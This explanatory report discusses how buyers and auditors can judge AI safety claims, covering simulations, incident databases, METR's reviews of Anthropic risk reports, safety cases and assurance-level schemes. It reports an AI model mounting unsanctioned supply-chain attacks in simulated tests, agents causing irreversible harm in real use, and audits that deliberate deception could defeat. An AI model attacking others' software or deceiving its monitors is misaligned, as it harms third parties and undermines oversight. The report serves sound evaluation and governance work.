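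Simulations are an especially uncertain guide to how a model will behave in real use, but they are sometimes the only responsible way to test it. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers used language models to simulate the whole setting, so that the model could attack other organizations' software without hurting anyone. GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. This is useful evidence that a newer model can be worse in some respects, although the rate of attacks in real use could be higher or lower.

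### Reports from real use

Incident monitoring avoids artificial tests because it records events from real use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public posts about misbehaving AI agents. Its published set has 3,607 reports, which a language model sorted by type and severity. The model rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and about four fifths as negligible or minor.

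Nobody has verified these reports, which come from programmers' sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A school secretary whose AI assistant deleted a class list probably wouldn't post there. The biggest gap is that nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. The 121 severe incidents would be alarming among 10,000 tasks but remarkably few among 10 billion.

Counting incidents can also penalize careful vendors. A company that gives teachers a button for reporting bad answers will collect more reports than one that doesn't. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue similarly that a firm that documents its system's weaknesses puts itself at a disadvantage to one that keeps quiet, because competitors and plaintiffs can use what it discloses.

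Aviation and medicine deal with this partly by making reports compulsory. The United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for such systems until at least December 2027.

A vendor with good records could gather better evidence than complaints. The tutor's company could have someone check 30,000 randomly chosen lessons from last year for dangerous answers. At five minutes each, that would take one person more than a year, which is expensive for a start-up but not for a company whose product has two million users. The total number of lessons would be known, and because the lessons were real, the model would have had no test to recognize. But this evidence arrives only after children have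 used the product.

### What outside reviewers can see

A company can also let outsiders examine its evidence. The industry's Frontier Model Forum describes such assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, make methods more robust and bring in missing expertise. These assessments vary widely in depth. At OpenAI, for example, some outside partners run their own tests while others review how the company ran its tests, and a vendor could describe either as "independently assessed".

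METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, has reviewed parts of several reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. These reviews illustrate how much an outside review depends on the reviewer's access.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR didn't have to show that the models were dangerous to reach this conclusion, because a safety claim can fail if the argument for it is weak.

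*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a later and much more limited review, based only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions, but readers know this only because the reviewers disclosed the terms.

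METR's staff got far more access to review another section of the August report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public and private versions of that report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

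The public statement was literally consistent with 1.97 but would have led most readers to imagine a lower number. METR judged that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version could not have found this problem.

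Assessors with deeper access, however, may be unable to publish their best evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

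This is probably better evidence than any summary Anthropic could have published alone. But the public has to trust METR instead of checking its reasoning. Buyers will rarely find a review that offers both deep access and full publication, so anyone ranking outside reviews would have to decide which matters more.

### Safety cases and seven kinds of evidence

All this evidence can go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them.

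For the reading tutor, the main claim might be that it is safe for second-graders to use in class with a teacher present. Part of that claim would be that it gives dangerous answers to fewer than one child in 10,000. The evidence might be 30,000 test conversations with no dangerous answers. The argument would be the reasons to think those conversations resemble real lessons, and a reviewer should examine those reasons most closely. A logic model for a Tier 4 product is similar, but a safety case has to support its claim with evidence about the system itself.

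Lee and colleagues sort the evidence into seven families. The examples in this table are invented.

| Family | Example for the reading tutor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 30,000 test conversations without a dangerous answer | Whether real children talk like the test |
| Mechanistic | Researchers find what inside the model responds to signs of distress | How often that response fails |
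| Comparative | The tutor gives fewer dangerous answers than the chatbot it replaces | Whether the old chatbot was safe enough |
| Expert-driven | Child psychologists approve 200 sample answers | Rare failures |
| Formal methods | A proof that the software deletes every recording after the lesson | Everything the proof doesn't cover, such as what the tutor says |
| Operational or field data | A year of incident reports from schools | Harms that nobody reported |
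| Model-based | Another AI plays the part of distressed children | Whether real children behave that way |

The value of each kind of evidence in this table depends on the safety claim, so the table can't be turned into a single ranking with formal proof at the top and expert opinion at the bottom. The proof that the software deletes recordings, however rigorous, is no evidence about dangerous answers. The psychologists' opinion would be more relevant there, even though 200 approved answers only support an upper limit of about one dangerous answer in 67.

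Lee and colleagues don't rank the families, and they expect them to overlap. For example, a comparison of two chatbots in real classrooms would be comparative, empirical and operational at once, so an official who had to assign it to a single tier would have no obvious choice.

Medicine's hierarchy of evidence, which runs from expert opinion through observational studies to randomized trials and systematic reviews, mostly ranks ways of finding out whether a treatment works. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite it as proof that evidence levels are workable. But for rare side effects, regulators also rely on reports from doctors and patients after a drug goes on sale, because the trials are too small to find them.

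Evidence can be ranked once the claim is specified. For the claim about dangerous answers, 30,000 randomly chosen real lessons are stronger evidence than 30,000 scripted tests, which are stronger than 200 answers that a psychologist approved. For the claim about recordings, a proof or an inspection of the code would rank first. A useful ranking would therefore start with a named harm, and a product might need several rankings.

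Safety cases for AI also go out of date in ways that a case for a bridge does not, because developers discover some abilities only after training a model, and the model's supplier can change it without the company that built the tutor knowing. Lee and colleagues propose software that updates the case as test results arrive, validation by a government body or accredited outsider, and a registry where agencies could share cases that have passed. They illustrate their method with an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. A registry would suit non-expert buyers, since few school officials could judge a long technical argument, but someone would have to pay experts to review the cases.

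### Two proposals for AI tiers

Recent proposals would give buyers a simpler label. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, writing for the Digital Trust Council in July 2026, want independent bodies to certify AI systems in use rather than models in isolation. Every certified system would have to meet the same minimum standards for governance and risk. The lowest tier would rely on evidence many responsible companies already have, such as safety tests and incident records. Higher tiers would need stronger evidence that the system benefits the people it affects.

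The researchers reviewed ten existing schemes and frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, and found that none required evidence that a system did any good. Their proposal would require such evidence. They hope buyers will make the certificate matter by asking for it, as happened with SOC 2 reports on data security. Some states may act before then. In June 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot program for independent organizations that verify whether AI systems meet the state's safety objectives.

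The proposed tiers would rank products by evidence of benefit, while holding all of them to the same minimum safety standard. A top-tier AI tutor would have better evidence that children learn from it, but it might be no safer than one in the lowest tier. Parents and officials would very likely assume it was safer. The proposal also leaves open when a rating would expire and who would pay the certifier, which affects whom the certifier has to please.

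*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scheme specifically for safety and security at the companies that build the most capable models. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in the findings.

| Level | Typical audit | What it would probably miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of tests on one system, relying heavily on the company's word | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
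| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, with internal documents, staff interviews and repeats of the company's own tests | Sophisticated fraud and problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years of access to all models and decisions | Elaborate deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

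Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. By these definitions, METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic look closest to AAL-2, though they covered only one topic. The October review was based only on Anthropic's report. It would fall short of AAL-1 because the reviewers ran no tests of their own.

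The AALs disclose more uncertainty than most labels, because each comes with a list of what the audit cannot detect. Ratings would also be temporary. An audit would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the rating would drop or go under review when something material changed. Brundage and colleagues admit that nobody has agreed on what counts as material. Schools would face the same problem if they asked vendors to repeat trials after major updates.

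An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A buyer who sees "audited at AAL-2" in a brochure therefore also needs the audit's conclusion to judge the safeguards.

The scheme would also help schools only indirectly. An audit of the company that built the underlying model would not cover the tutor's prompt, its interface or how it stores recordings. A small vendor could hardly afford even an AAL-1 audit of its own, which would cost about as much as the $500,000 trial in the earlier examples. But Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defense, where one large contract could justify the expense.

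### The lesson of the Common Criteria

Buyers of computer security products have had a similar scale since the 1990s. The Common Criteria, an international standard, has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 ("functionally tested") to EAL7 ("formally verified design and tested"). A higher level mainly means that a laboratory examined the product more deeply and rigorously.

The laboratory compares the product with a security target, which lists the protections the product should have and the threats it should resist. The vendor usually writes this document, sometimes following a standard set of requirements called a protection profile. A product with modest aims can therefore earn a higher level than one with ambitious aims, and a buyer who compares only the levels may pick the wrong one.

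Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned an EAL4 rating in 2002. The evaluation used the US National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which assumed cooperative users and required protection only against accidental or casual attempts to break in. These assumptions suited a well-run office network but not a computer exposed to attackers on the internet. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through machines running Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate did not cover such an attack, but a buyer who knew only the EAL4 rating could not have known that.

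All three schemes leave room for this kind of mistake.

| | Independent certification | AI Assurance Levels | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | A certifier with no conflict of interest with the AI industry | Independent auditors, with accreditation from AAL-2 | A licensed laboratory, with a national body that issues the certificate |
| Who pays | Not specified | Undecided at the lower levels; at AAL-3, someone other than the audited company | Usually the vendor |
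| What a non-expert sees | A tier | A level and a public summary, possibly with redactions | A level from EAL1 to EAL7, and public documents that few buyers read |
| When the rating lapses | Not specified, though evaluation should be continuous | When a stated condition no longer holds or a time limit passes | It covers only the tested version, and certificates normally move to an archive after five years |
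| What a higher level means | Stronger evidence of benefit | A more confident auditor | A deeper examination |
| What a buyer may think it means | A safer product | A safer company | A more secure product |

The American branch of the Common Criteria has since largely abandoned the numbered levels. It now evaluates each type of product, such as firewalls or mobile devices, against a detailed profile. All firewalls are evaluated against the same list of threats, so a vendor can no longer earn a higher level by choosing threats that are easier to counter.

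School districts could use this idea without adopting the ladder. A group of districts could write a profile for AI reading tutors that names the harms they care about, sets a maximum rate for each, and specifies how to test for it. The label would read something like "dangerous answers: none in 30,000 randomly chosen lessons, model version of August 2026". This is longer than "Tier 2" but hard to misread. The profile would still miss any harm the districts had not thought of, so they would have to revise it as incident reports came in.
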